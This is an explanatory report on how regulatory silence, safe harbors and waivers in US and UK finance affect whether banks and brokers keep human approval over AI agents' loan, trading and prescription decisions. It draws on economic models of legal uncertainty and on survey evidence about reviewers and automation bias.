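# Regulatory silence, safe harbors and the removal of human oversight from AI systems

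## What are regulatory silence and safe harbors, and what does each permit?

Regulatory silence is the absence of any rule or guidance on whether, or how, existing law applies to a given use of AI. A safe harbor is a stated set of conditions under which the authorities will not treat conduct as a violation. Both matter when a firm uses AI for consequential decisions, such as those about a loan, a prescription or a trade, and needs to know whether a person has to approve each decision before it takes effect. If a regulator has published an answer, the firm can follow it; otherwise, the firm has to judge for itself what the law allows and how much risk to accept.

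A current example comes from US banking. On April 17, 2026, three federal regulators replaced guidance on model risk that dated from 2011: the Federal Reserve; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a quantitative model is wrong or is used for a job it does not suit. In a footnote to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies said that generative and agentic AI were "not within the scope of this guidance" because they were "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces text and other content, as chatbots do, while agentic AI takes actions, such as moving money or sending a customer a decision.

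### The April 2026 guidance

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This covers conventional credit scores and machine-learning scores that neither generate content nor act, but not spreadsheet arithmetic or software that follows fixed rules. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Sound practice for the models it covers includes testing, validation (usually before first use), monitoring of results afterwards, and "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get it changed. The new text no longer requires banks to review each model at least once a year, or the board or its delegates to review the policies every year, as the 2011 version did (Sullivan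 & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

Banks are still expected to control their use of generative and agentic AI, even though the guidance leaves it out. In the same footnote that excludes it, the agencies wrote that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls on any tool the guidance doesn't cover. In another footnote, they kept their power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that come from managing model risk badly. Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that the excluded tools remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. The exclusion would not protect a bank whose AI agent lent heavily to people who could not repay.

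The exclusion also took away less than it might seem. The guidance is not binding even for the models it covers, and the agencies state that non-compliance will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. Effective challenge requires experts to examine how the model performs as a whole, but it does not require a loan officer to review each loan. Had the agencies kept AI agents in scope, banks would still not have known from the guidance who must approve an individual decision. They probably did lose a shared standard that they and their examiners could cite when they disagreed about whether the controls were good enough.

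Most commentators took the footnote as a sign that regulators were stepping back, according to *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, in American Banker. The piece argues instead that the technology was moving too fast for any fixed framework and that existing duties continue in the meantime. A second American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, emphasizes how much bankers now have to sort out alone. On either reading of the footnote, the bank must decide for itself what to do about the human reviewer.

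Regulators continued to discuss AI with banks. In June, sources told Reuters that officials were asking banks how they use AI without yet prescribing anything (The Financial Express, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, 2026). Tolomia (2026), citing the same reporting in Quartz, wrote that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise the subject in every routine examination. The OCC also wrote in its spring risk report that banks might extend generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions", as quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

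In November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The agency now uses that term for AI, following an executive order. The OCC names credit decisions among the uses it has in mind, and suggests that uses with more serious consequences "may warrant" tighter limits on autonomy and more direct human oversight. It gives more weight to consequences than to technical sophistication, so a simple rule-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework sets no enforceable standards and no new expectations for banks. National banks now have a good idea of what their examiners will look at, but they still do not know whether an agent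 may decide a loan alone.

### Four degrees of human involvement

"Human oversight" covers several different arrangements. To compare them, suppose a bakery asks its bank for a $40,000 loan to replace an oven. An AI agent reads the accounts, mistakes a one-off repair bill for a monthly expense, and decides to reject the application.

Under prior approval, the decision stays in a queue until a loan officer approves it. If the officer notices the repair bill, the bank makes the loan and the bakery's owner never learns that anything went wrong.

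Under later review of all decisions, the agent sends the refusal at once and the officer reads the file the next day. The officer can still reverse a mistaken refusal, but by then the bakery may have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate. If the agent had instead approved a loan it should have refused, the money might already have left the bank.

Under later review of a sample, the officer reads only some of the files. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions a week, ten of them wrong, and the officer reads a random 5 percent. The chance that the officer sees at least one of the ten is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Over some months, a sample of this size may well reveal that the agent misreads repair bills, but it does very little for this particular bakery, whose file has only a one-in-twenty chance of being read.

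With no routine review, a person opens the file only if the bakery complains or an auditor asks for it.

Autonomous operation means that the AI system's decisions take effect without a person's prior approval, so it includes every arrangement after the first. The important distinction is therefore between prior approval and later review. A bank can switch from one to the other without dismissing anyone, since reading every file after the decision takes about as many hours as reading it before. A bank can also keep prior approval on paper while giving each officer so many files that they just click to approve them. As a result, counting staff and counting approvals will sometimes give different answers about whether oversight has shrunk.

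The OCC's framework distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" from "human-on-the-loop" oversight. Morrison Foerster summarizes the first as review and approval before an output is used, which is prior approval, and the second as active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. That monitor may be able to halt the agent at noon, but the refusal it sent at eleven has already reached the bakery. Human-on-the-loop oversight is therefore autonomous operation under the definition above, even though a person can stop the agent.

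### What each legal instrument protects

A firm that wants to drop prior approval without relying on silence alone may find protection in several kinds of instrument, listed here from most to least protective.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | What a firm can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone within its terms | Agencies and courts must apply it until the legislature changes it |
| Rule | Everyone within its terms | The agency must follow it until it formally amends it; a court can strike it down |
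| Waiver | A named firm or activity | One named legal requirement does not apply; all other law does |
| Sandbox | The firms admitted | A supervised, time-limited test, sometimes with a waiver attached |
| No-action letter | Usually the firm that asked, on the facts it described | Agency staff will not recommend enforcement; courts and private plaintiffs remain free to act |
| Guidance | Any firm that reads it | A usually non-binding account of how the agency reads or will apply the law |
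| Enforcement discretion | Whomever the agency leaves alone | The requirement stays on the books and the agency can start enforcing it again |

The middle of this ranking is debatable. A waiver ranks above a no-action letter because it removes the requirement, while the letter only records what staff intend to do about a possible breach. A sandbox without a waiver gives a firm little more than a regulator's attention, so it would rank lower. Guidance gives each firm less assurance than a letter but reaches far more firms, so an agency that wanted to change practice across an industry might achieve more with guidance.

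Safe harbors have no row of their own because a legislature or agency can put one in a statute, a rule or a piece of guidance. Under one possible safe harbor, a lender would not breach a given duty if it tested its agent every quarter, kept a log of decisions, and let any rejected applicant ask for a human. That provision would protect the bank in court against the bakery if it were in a statute, but in guidance it would show only how one agency planned to behave. The April guidance contains no safe harbor. A bank will not face criticism merely for departing from it, but it also gets no promise of protection for following every principle.

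Utah's program for AI shows how narrow even a fairly strong permission can be. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, signs agreements that relax or set aside a state rule for a test period, combining a waiver with a sandbox. Under the terms described in the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement covers one named company, one product and one defined set of tasks. It lasts at most twelve months, with up to two one-year extensions, and the office may end it at any time for any reason. It affects only the state's administrative enforcement, so patients can still sue for malpractice.

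### The two legal defaults

What a firm may do when the regulator has said nothing depends on the legal default, and there are two.

Prescribing medicine is forbidden unless allowed. A prescription has to come from a licensed practitioner, so an AI company in Utah may not start if the state is silent. It first needs an agreement signed by both the state's AI office and the head of the agency that regulates the profession. The agreement allows the company's system to renew prescriptions that a physician has already written. In the first phase, a physician reviews each refill before it goes to a pharmacist. In the second, the system may send the refill directly, without the physician's prior approval that would otherwise still be required.

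A bank may use any tool to judge loan applications unless a rule forbids it. It needs a charter to operate, but it does not need a separate license for each piece of software its lending department uses. The April footnote did not stop a bank from letting an agent decide the bakery's loan, as long as the bank obeyed lending law and could defend the practice as safe and sound. Whether permission is needed depends on the act rather than the industry, so a bank still needs approval to buy another bank, while a clinic may use AI to schedule appointments without asking anyone.

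When an act is already lawful, a safe harbor reduces the chance that a firm will later be penalized for misreading the law, whereas a waiver permits an act that would otherwise be unlawful. Even if waivers removed many physicians from routine prescription refills, that would therefore be weak evidence about how a safe harbor would affect loan officers.

Some laws add a deadline, after which an agency's failure to answer counts as consent. Under the European Union's 2006 Services Directive, an applicant who gets no reply within the set period is generally authorized, though member states can make exceptions and the directive excludes financial services and healthcare. In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug in people thirty days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency objects. Some proposed AI sandbox bills would work similarly.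 An unanswered application is very different from the April footnote, because the agency has a specific plan in front of it and knows when its silence will count as approval.

### Three kinds of silence

Firms can also learn different things from a regulator's silence, depending on how it came about.

Sometimes no text addresses a technology because nobody considered it when the rules were written. The 2011 guidance predated generative AI, but Sullivan & Cromwell read its definition of a model as broad enough to cover a wide range of quantitative tools. A bank could argue for or against applying the guidance to generative AI by analogy, but it could not tell what the regulators thought or whether they had considered the question.

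Regulators sometimes start work on guidance and do not finish it. In March 2021, five federal agencies issued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which asked about governance, controls and the difficulties of adopting AI. Five years later, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, described the agencies' plans for another request for information, this time naming generative and agentic AI. Such requests consist of questions, so they reveal little about what the agencies will decide. A published draft reveals more. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), dated November 13, announced that four agencies had given the public longer to respond to draft guidance on banks'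 outside suppliers. A bank can use such a draft to predict the final guidance, but the agencies may still change it or let it lapse.

The April footnote is an express exclusion. In one way it is the most informative of the three, because it shows that the regulators considered agentic AI and chose to leave it out. The bank can no longer stretch the guidance to cover its agents and claim compliance, but it also has less reason to fear that an examiner will apply the guidance to them. A cautious bank might still conclude that regulators who call a technology novel will scrutinize the first bank that makes a mistake with it.

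### What would count as evidence

Whether regulatory silence keeps human oversight in place is a separate question from whether explicit permission speeds the removal of that oversight. Banks might keep their loan officers through years of silence and drop them within months of a safe harbor. Or they might drop them during the silence, in which case there would be none left to remove when a safe harbor arrived.

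The most direct evidence would be the share of decisions on one task that a person approves before they take effect. Researchers would measure that share before and after a change in the rules, both in firms that received permission and in similar firms that did not. The comparison group is essential because AI systems improve from month to month whatever regulators do, and the firms that apply for a waiver are likely to be those that already wanted to drop the reviewer. Sampling rates and reviewers' hours would provide the remaining evidence.

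Research on these instruments mostly measures money raised, firms entering a market and days until approval, rather than the removal of human oversight. Such figures can overstate or understate that removal. Ten new lenders could come through a sandbox with a loan officer approving every loan, and an old bank could end prior approval in a year when no new lender appeared. The April guidance and the OCC's framework show what banks may do, but they contain no counts. Utah's refill agreements come closer to a direct measure. When a company there moves from the first phase to the second, a physician's prior approval of each refill ends by definition, and the company has to file monthly reports on its system's performance.

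## Why would a firm keep a human reviewer when the rules are unclear?

If no regulator has said whether an AI agent may decide loans alone, a bank that removes its loan officers from the process saves their pay but accepts a legal risk it cannot measure well. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1980s, mostly with railroads, drivers and factories in mind. Their models help explain why one firm keeps its reviewers and another does not, and suggest that regulatory silence gives firms less reason for caution than it seems to.

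### How much care to take

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) models a firm that must act before it knows what a court will require. Later writers usually cite the published version, Craswell and Calfee (1986).

Write x for the amount of care a bank takes, such as the share of loan decisions that an officer checks. Let c(x) be the cost of that care, L(x) the loss that the remaining mistakes cause, and P(x) the chance that the bank has to pay for that loss. More care raises c and lowers both P and L. The bank picks the x that minimizes

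c(x) + P(x)L(x).

At the minimum, a little more care costs exactly as much as it saves. This gives the first-order condition

c′(x) = −P′(x)L(x) − P(x)L′(x).

Since P′ and L′ are negative, both terms on the right are savings. The bank saves −P′(x)L(x) because extra care makes liability less likely, and it saves −P(x)L′(x) because extra care reduces the damage it might have to pay for. (Calfee and Craswell measured how risky the conduct was rather than how careful, so the signs in their equations run the other way.)

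Society bears the whole loss, whoever pays for it in the end. The best level of care for society, x*, therefore satisfies c′(x*) = −L′(x*). Substituting this into the bank's condition shows that the bank takes more care than x* when

−P′(x*)L(x*) > [1 − P(x*)] × [−L′(x*)]

and less care when the inequality is reversed. The left side is the bank's reward for moving further away from the point where liability begins. The right side is the harm that the bank could prevent but ignores, because it may never have to pay. If the bank knew that courts required exactly x*, neither would matter. Slightly less care would expose it to the full damages, and slightly more would gain it nothing.

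Suppose that checking a share x of decisions costs the bank $5m × x², because the first checks use officers' spare time and later ones need new staff. Unchecked mistakes cause $5m × (1 − x) of losses. The best share for society is 50 percent. The bank thinks a court will require some share between 30 and 70 percent, with every value in that range equally likely. If every shortfall leads to a successful claim for all the losses, the bank does best by checking about 61 percent of decisions. If only half of shortfalls lead to such claims, it does best by checking about 47 percent. If three in ten do, it does best by checking just 15 percent, which is below any share it thinks the court might require.

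Schwartz (1998) concluded in *Legal Error*, a survey of this research, that too much care is the usual result unless opinions about what the law requires vary a great deal. Calfee and Craswell showed that too much care can result even if courts are equally likely to demand too much and too little. They found that too little care is most likely where the best level of care leaves almost no risk, since the firm then has only small damages to avoid. They also showed that a risk-averse firm will take more care than their basic model implies.

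Laboratory evidence fits this pattern. In *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016) varied how unpredictable a legal standard was. Participants took more care than the efficient standard required when unpredictability was low, and less when it was high. But they made their choices by moving a slider that displayed the payoff at each position. Baker and Raskolnikov point out in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that such an abstract task could represent doubt about what the law means or doubt about getting caught.

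A slightly vague rule may therefore make firms more careful than a clear one. But rules that don't address AI agents leave a much wider range of possible requirements. A court might expect an officer to approve every loan, or might accept loans that no officer approved. The theory and the experiment both suggest that firms facing this much uncertainty could take too little care, though neither measured whether any firm removed its reviewers.

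The bank's incentive to keep human reviewers also depends on which losses it would have to pay for. Schwartz uses an example from the legal scholar Kahan. A cricket ground builds a ten-foot fence, and a court later decides that it should have been eleven feet. If a ball flies far above both heights and hits someone, another foot of fence would have made no difference, so the owner should not have to pay. Likewise, a bank would owe compensation only for mistakes that an officer would have caught. This rule removes the incentive to take too much care and leaves only the incentive to take too little. Schwartz suspects that courts often make the firm pay for all the losses when they cannot tell which ones proper care would have prevented. A bank with good records of what its officers used to catch could more easily argue for paying less.

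### Removing the reviewers altogether

A bank may only be able to keep or drop prior approval for a line of business, with no options in between.

Suppose that removing the reviewers saves $5m a year and adds $1m a year in errors. If a court or regulator later judges the removal unlawful, the penalty is $20m for that year. Keeping the reviewers costs $5m. Removing them costs $1m plus $20m × p, where p is the chance of the penalty. Removal is cheaper when

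1 + 20p < 5,

so the bank removes its reviewers when it puts p below 20 percent. At 15 percent it expects to gain $1m a year, and at 30 percent it expects to lose $2m.

Nobody can look up the true value of p while the regulator is silent. Two banks with the same software and the same customers could make opposite decisions about keeping a human reviewer because one bank's lawyers estimate p at 15 percent and the other's at 25 percent. The penalty is also uncertain, and a bank whose insurance excludes AI losses has more to lose from it.

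The calculation also assumes that a bank with reviewers faces no risk of a penalty, which overstates the protection they give. In the yes-or-no models that Schwartz surveys, a chance of punishment despite compliance makes compliance less attractive. If the bank faced a 5 percent chance of the same penalty even with an officer approving every loan, the officers would lower its risk only from p to 5 percent. The bank would then remove them whenever p was below 25 percent.

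### What a safe harbor changes

Now suppose the regulator offers a safe harbor. The bank faces no penalty if it reviews a sample of decisions, which costs $0.5m a year, and files reports, which cost another $0.3m. Removing the reviewers now costs $1.8m a year, including the cost of errors, against $5m for keeping them. The bank therefore saves $3.2m a year by removing them, whatever it previously thought about p.

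The firm could still remove the reviewers without using the safe harbor, for an expected gain of $4m − $20m × p, where p is the probability of a $20m penalty. Using the safe harbor is more profitable when p is above 4 percent, because the expected penalty then exceeds the $0.8m cost of meeting the conditions.

| Bank's estimate of p | Without the safe harbor | With the safe harbor available |
|---|---|---|
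| Below 4% | Removes reviewers | Removes reviewers and ignores the safe harbor |
| 4% to 20% | Removes reviewers | Removes reviewers and adds sampled review |
| Above 20% | Keeps prior approval | Removes reviewers and adds sampled review |

Only banks in the bottom row drop prior approval because of the safe harbor. Banks in the middle row had already dropped it, and the safe harbor gives them more oversight than before. A researcher who only counted the banks using the safe harbor would wrongly conclude that it removed reviewers in both rows.

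Even partial protection can change the decision. A no-action letter leaves private plaintiffs free to sue, so it might lower p from 30 percent to 10 percent rather than to zero. If meeting the conditions cost the same $0.8m, the bank would still expect to gain $1.2m a year from removing its reviewers.

Firms may even ask for rules that are stricter than they would like. Baker and Raskolnikov consider regulators who pursue the worst violations first, or whose penalties rise with the size of the violation. Under such regulators, a firm gets no reward if it turns out to have done far more than the law required, but it risks being pursued first or penalized heavily if it did far less. Greater uncertainty makes both outcomes more likely, so on balance it hurts the firm. Baker and Raskolnikov use this to explain why large, well-advised companies lobby agencies for clarity and accept less favorable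 rules in exchange.

They reach the opposite result for firms that need permission before they can act, if the regulator is cautious and approves only proposals that easily clear the legal standard. Uncertainty then leaves a chance that the regulator will read the law as requiring little. If the regulator reads it strictly, the firm only gets a refusal, no matter how far its proposal fell short. An AI prescribing company could therefore prefer a vague standard for approval, while a bank that is already free to act would prefer a clear one.

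### When it pays to wait

Even without any penalty, a bank might postpone automation to avoid paying for a system that new guidance could make useless. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) showed that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when waiting would cost more than the information gained would be worth.

Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) illustrates this with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $300 after costs, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The firm should wait, even though building now would be profitable. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build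 at once, because the lost sales would outweigh the benefit of waiting. Pindyck and Avinash Dixit set out the wider theory in a 1994 book, and economists often call the benefit of waiting the Dixit-Pindyck option value.

The same reasoning applies to a bank's reviewers. Suppose automation brings a net gain of $4m a year for five years. The regulator will publish guidance after the first year, and the bank gives it an even chance of being favorable. If the guidance is unfavorable, the reviewers return and the gains stop. This example leaves out discounting and penalties for now.

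If the bank acts now, it earns $4m in the first year and has an even chance of earning another $16m. Its expected return is therefore $12m minus the set-up cost, which it can't recover. If it waits, it has an even chance of earning $16m, and it pays the set-up cost only if the guidance is favorable.

| Sunk cost | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | $12m − $10m = $2m | ½ × ($16m − $10m) = $3m |
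| $1m | $12m − $1m = $11m | ½ × ($16m − $1m) = $7.5m |

The bank waits if the system costs $10m and acts if it costs $1m. Waiting gives up $4m of first-year gains and saves half the sunk cost on average, so the break-even point is a sunk cost of $8m.

An agent that the bank rents by the month and connects to its existing software probably resembles the $1m case. Rebuilding the whole lending system around the agent would be closer to the $10m case. Pindyck notes that hiring, training and firing costs also make employment partly irreversible. If bringing the officers back after unfavorable guidance cost more than $7m, the bank would do better to wait even with the $1m system.

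Waiting becomes less attractive the longer the guidance takes. If the guidance were due after two years instead of one, waiting would give up $8m of gains, and the break-even sunk cost would double to $16m. The bank with the $10m system would now go ahead. A regulator that promises an answer by a set date may therefore hold back more automation than one that gives no date.

The risk of a penalty, however, gives a firm a reason to keep its human reviewers until guidance arrives. Suppose the bank with the $1m system fears that, if guidance is unfavorable, it could face the $20m penalty for what it did in the first year. It should wait if it thinks the chance of a penalty after unfavorable guidance is above 35 percent. Silence therefore keeps human reviewers in place mainly where automation is expensive to reverse. Elsewhere, it does so only if the firm expects to be punished for what it did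 before the guidance came out.

Data on ordinary investment support the link with irreversibility. Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, used an index built from news reports and found that companies invest less when policy is more uncertain, especially if their investments are hard to reverse. They estimated that doubling policy uncertainty lowers quarterly investment rates by about 8.7 percent (Purdue University, 2017). They measured capital spending across the economy, so their figure cannot be used to estimate how many reviewers a bank would keep.

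Some firms go ahead despite the uncertainty. *Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht, 2009) found that German power companies did not necessarily postpone investment while regulation was unsettled, partly because they wanted to secure resources that would help them compete. A bank might likewise automate early if it feared losing borrowers to a rival that answers applications in minutes. A bank renting software would have even less reason to wait than a power company building under uncertain rules.

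### Pilots and confidence in the system

A bank can also try out the agent without committing to it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares full deployment, waiting and a pilot that builds know-how but does not earn the full operating profit. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of that know-how exceeds the pilot's cost. In lending, the agent could draft every decision while an officer still approved each one. The bank would learn how often the agent was right and would be ready to move quickly once guidance arrived.

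Tewari, a technology investor, also shows that rapid progress in AI can delay deployment when a system installed today would benefit little from improvements in later models. A bank might then keep its loan officers because it expects a much better agent next year, even if the law were clear. Tewari's results come from a theoretical model rather than data on firms, but they suggest that seeing officers still at work during a regulatory silence does not establish that the silence kept them there.

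In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all practitioners described human review as the current default, and many expected looser monitoring to replace it. One who worked in energy wanted people in the loop at first, then gradually removed as confidence in the system grew. The exception was defense surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. The interviewee there said the law, rather than the technology, kept the person in place, and that it would change quickly in an active conflict. These are expectations rather than counts of reviewers, but they suggest that firms are more likely to keep human reviewers when the law explicitly prohibits removing them than when it is silent.

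### Someone to blame

A reviewer can also be useful to a firm after something goes wrong, because the reviewer may take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them, and argues that responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the person absorbs the blame and the technology's reputation survives. EPIC, a professional organization, adds in its summary of the idea that this may happen "accidentally or intentionally".

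The agent rejected the bakery's loan application after misreading a repair bill. If an officer clicked to approve the refusal, the bank can blame the officer for the mistake. The bank would usually still have to pay, because employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes at work. But blaming the officer may protect the agent from closer scrutiny, and the bank can cite the officer's review as evidence that it took reasonable care. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) discusses research that counts human oversight among the precautions AI providers should take to avoid liability.

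In the worked example, the bank's cheapest choice could be to keep officers who do not really review anything. Suppose it keeps a few officers, at a cost of $0.5m a year, and gives them so many files that they catch nothing. The agent's errors still cost $1m. If removing everyone would carry a 30 percent chance of the $20m penalty, and the officers' presence lowers that to 5 percent, the expected penalty is $1m and the total expected cost is $2.5m. Proper review costs $5m, and removing everyone has an expected cost of $7m.

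Whether such officers would lower the risk that much depends on how closely courts and regulators look. *Humanwashing* (2026) notes that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, insists that human input be "meaningful". The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override a high-risk system, so having someone present is not enough. But a regulator can see whether a firm assigned and trained a reviewer much more easily than whether that person would catch a mistake. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem, makes this point in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*.

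### Reviewers who check very little

Reviewers can also fail without anyone intending it. An officer who gets 20 files in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each. If the agent's speed raises that to 400 files, the officer has 72 seconds for each.

More time would not solve everything, because people tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. Bauer cites a randomized study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of errors, not of all diagnoses, so it does not show how often the clinicians were wrong or whether they would have done better without AI.

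People also anchor on a number they see before forming their own view. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in those decisions. It recommends varying oversight with the stakes and reserving approval of individual decisions for cases involving large sums or vulnerable people.

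Agents may make the reviewer's job even harder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention. Some experienced programmers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also cite Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Theirs is a position paper that gathers other people's findings, and some of its evidence is self-reported by users. The argument still matters for the waiting model, which assumes that the reviewers can return if the guidance is unfavorable, because officers who have spent two years clicking "approve" may no longer be good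 at judging a loan.

The bank can do something about most of this. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the causes of automation bias include the system's design, which the supplier controls, and motivation and working conditions, which the firm using the system controls. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue and adding deliberate pauses before important approvals. These measures slow the process, so a bank that keeps officers mainly for legal cover has little reason to adopt them.

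Outsiders would struggle to tell from approval records whether officers are paying attention. If officers overrule the agent in only 1 percent of cases, they may be inattentive, or the agent may be very good. A better test is to add known mistakes to the queue and count how many the officers catch.

### Predictions

If these models are right, firms that need no permission will start automating during a regulatory silence, beginning with tools they can easily switch off. They will hold back where reversing the change would mean rebuilding expensive systems or rehiring specialists. If firms with cheap, reversible tools still keep prior human approval for years, fear of penalties or distrust of the AI explains this better than the value of waiting.

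A bank is likely to drop prior approval before it cuts officers' jobs, because it can switch to later review and back within days, while replacing dismissed officers takes months.

Firms will probably also wait longer to remove a human reviewer when a regulator has promised guidance by a certain date than when nobody knows whether it will ever come.

Once a safe harbor takes effect, prior approval should fall at firms that kept it because they feared penalties, and sampled review should rise at firms that had already automated. If neither changes, legal risk was probably not why firms kept their reviewers.

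When an act is forbidden unless the law allows it, as with prescribing, regulatory silence is likely to keep a human reviewer in place. A cautious regulator will probably give its first approvals to companies that offer more human review than the law requires. Those companies will then probably remove reviewers in stages as the regulator allows more.

If firms keep reviewers mostly to take the blame, those reviewers will probably keep approving close to 100 percent of decisions while spending less and less time on each one. They will probably also miss most of the mistakes planted to test them.

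## What have banks and brokers done while guidance on AI agents was missing?

In the spring of 2026, neither US banks nor US brokers had a rule on whether an AI agent could make a loan or place a trade before a person approved it. Banks seem to have kept people involved in their most important decisions. Robinhood, a brokerage app, let customers' agents trade shares without a person approving each order, 40 days after the banking agencies left agents out of their guidance.

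### Banks' own agents

According to Goodwin, the OCC's spring risk report supported banks' "measured approach" to using generative and agentic AI in core operations and customer service, with human oversight as part of the workflow. Most uses aimed to raise productivity or improve customers' experience. The report came out within weeks of the April exclusion, so it probably describes habits banks formed under the 2011 guidance. "Human oversight" could mean an officer who approves every output or a manager who watches a dashboard.

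A June survey suggests that agents had more freedom than the OCC described. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those firms, or about 58 percent of all the firms, gave them autonomy, CIO Dive reported. These are shares of firms rather than of decisions, so a bank whose agent sorts support tickets on its own could count the same as one whose agent decides mortgages on its own. The survey and the OCC's description may therefore both be right.

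Some banks may keep people overseeing AI agents because they have no other control ready. American Banker cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21 percent had a mature way of governing them. A bank without spending limits, reliable logs or a tested way to stop an agent can still ask an officer to approve each action.

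Banks kept finding new uses for AI while guidance was missing. The OCC observed in its November framework that they were still deploying it in ways nobody had previously contemplated. The agency used AI to help write the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

None of this evidence includes the share of loans or payments that a person approved before and after April, so nobody can say whether the exclusion made banks more or less cautious, or had no effect.

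### The UK survey

The UK has better figures on autonomy, though they are older. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers. The share of firms using AI rose from 58 percent in 2022 to 75 percent in 2024, and another 10 percent planned to start within three years.

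The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that only one in 50 of those uses was fully autonomous. A further 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, and 24 percent of these were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions alone but needed a person for critical or ambiguous ones. Most of the models had low materiality, for instance because they affected few customers.

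The one-in-50 figure understates how often AI acted without prior approval. A semi-autonomous system that settles routine cases alone acts without prior approval in those cases. The survey also counts uses rather than decisions, so a fraud filter that checks a million payments a day counts the same as a tool that handles ten loans a week.

The 2024 figures appear to be the latest. According to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, the FCA and the Bank of England are working on an update. Until they publish it, the series does not cover what firms did once agents became common. The existing figures show that long before the US agencies wrote their footnote, UK firms rarely gave AI full autonomy, so the footnote cannot be the general reason financial firms keep people involved.

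It is less certain where the industry is heading. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarizes a global survey that found "traditional manual oversight" a poor fit for this technology, partly because errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* from CCAF, a research center at the University of Cambridge, also describes an industry moving toward increasingly autonomous agents. A firm that agrees with the survey's finding could slow its agents down until people can follow what they do, or it could stop having people follow them.

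### The request for information

In April the OCC (2026) said the banking agencies would issue a request for information on AI "in the near future". The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December, so there are no responses to report.

The evidence of what banks want is therefore indirect. American Banker reports that the American Bankers Association, the industry's main trade group, welcomed the April guidance because it made room for responsible innovation. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) also answered a White House request about how federal rules affect AI adoption, but that was six months before the exclusion.

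Some banks may not want guidance. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* reports that when the Federal Reserve and other agencies asked about machine learning some years earlier, dealers worried that the inquiry would lead to rules that stifled new models. This does not fit well with Baker and Raskolnikov's theory, in which large firms lobby for clarity. A bank that already uses agents under its general duties could reasonably prefer no guidance to strict guidance.

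The lack of a date also matters because a bank can't plan much around "in the near future." In the waiting model, the longer a bank expects to wait, the less reason it has to hold back.

### Outside agents in customers' accounts

Banks have been most explicit about outside AI agents. On October 13, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in an earnings discussion that the bank would restrict these agents' access to customer accounts (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). He called open access "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Dunya News, 2026, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*). The bank was developing its own tools to manage the risk.

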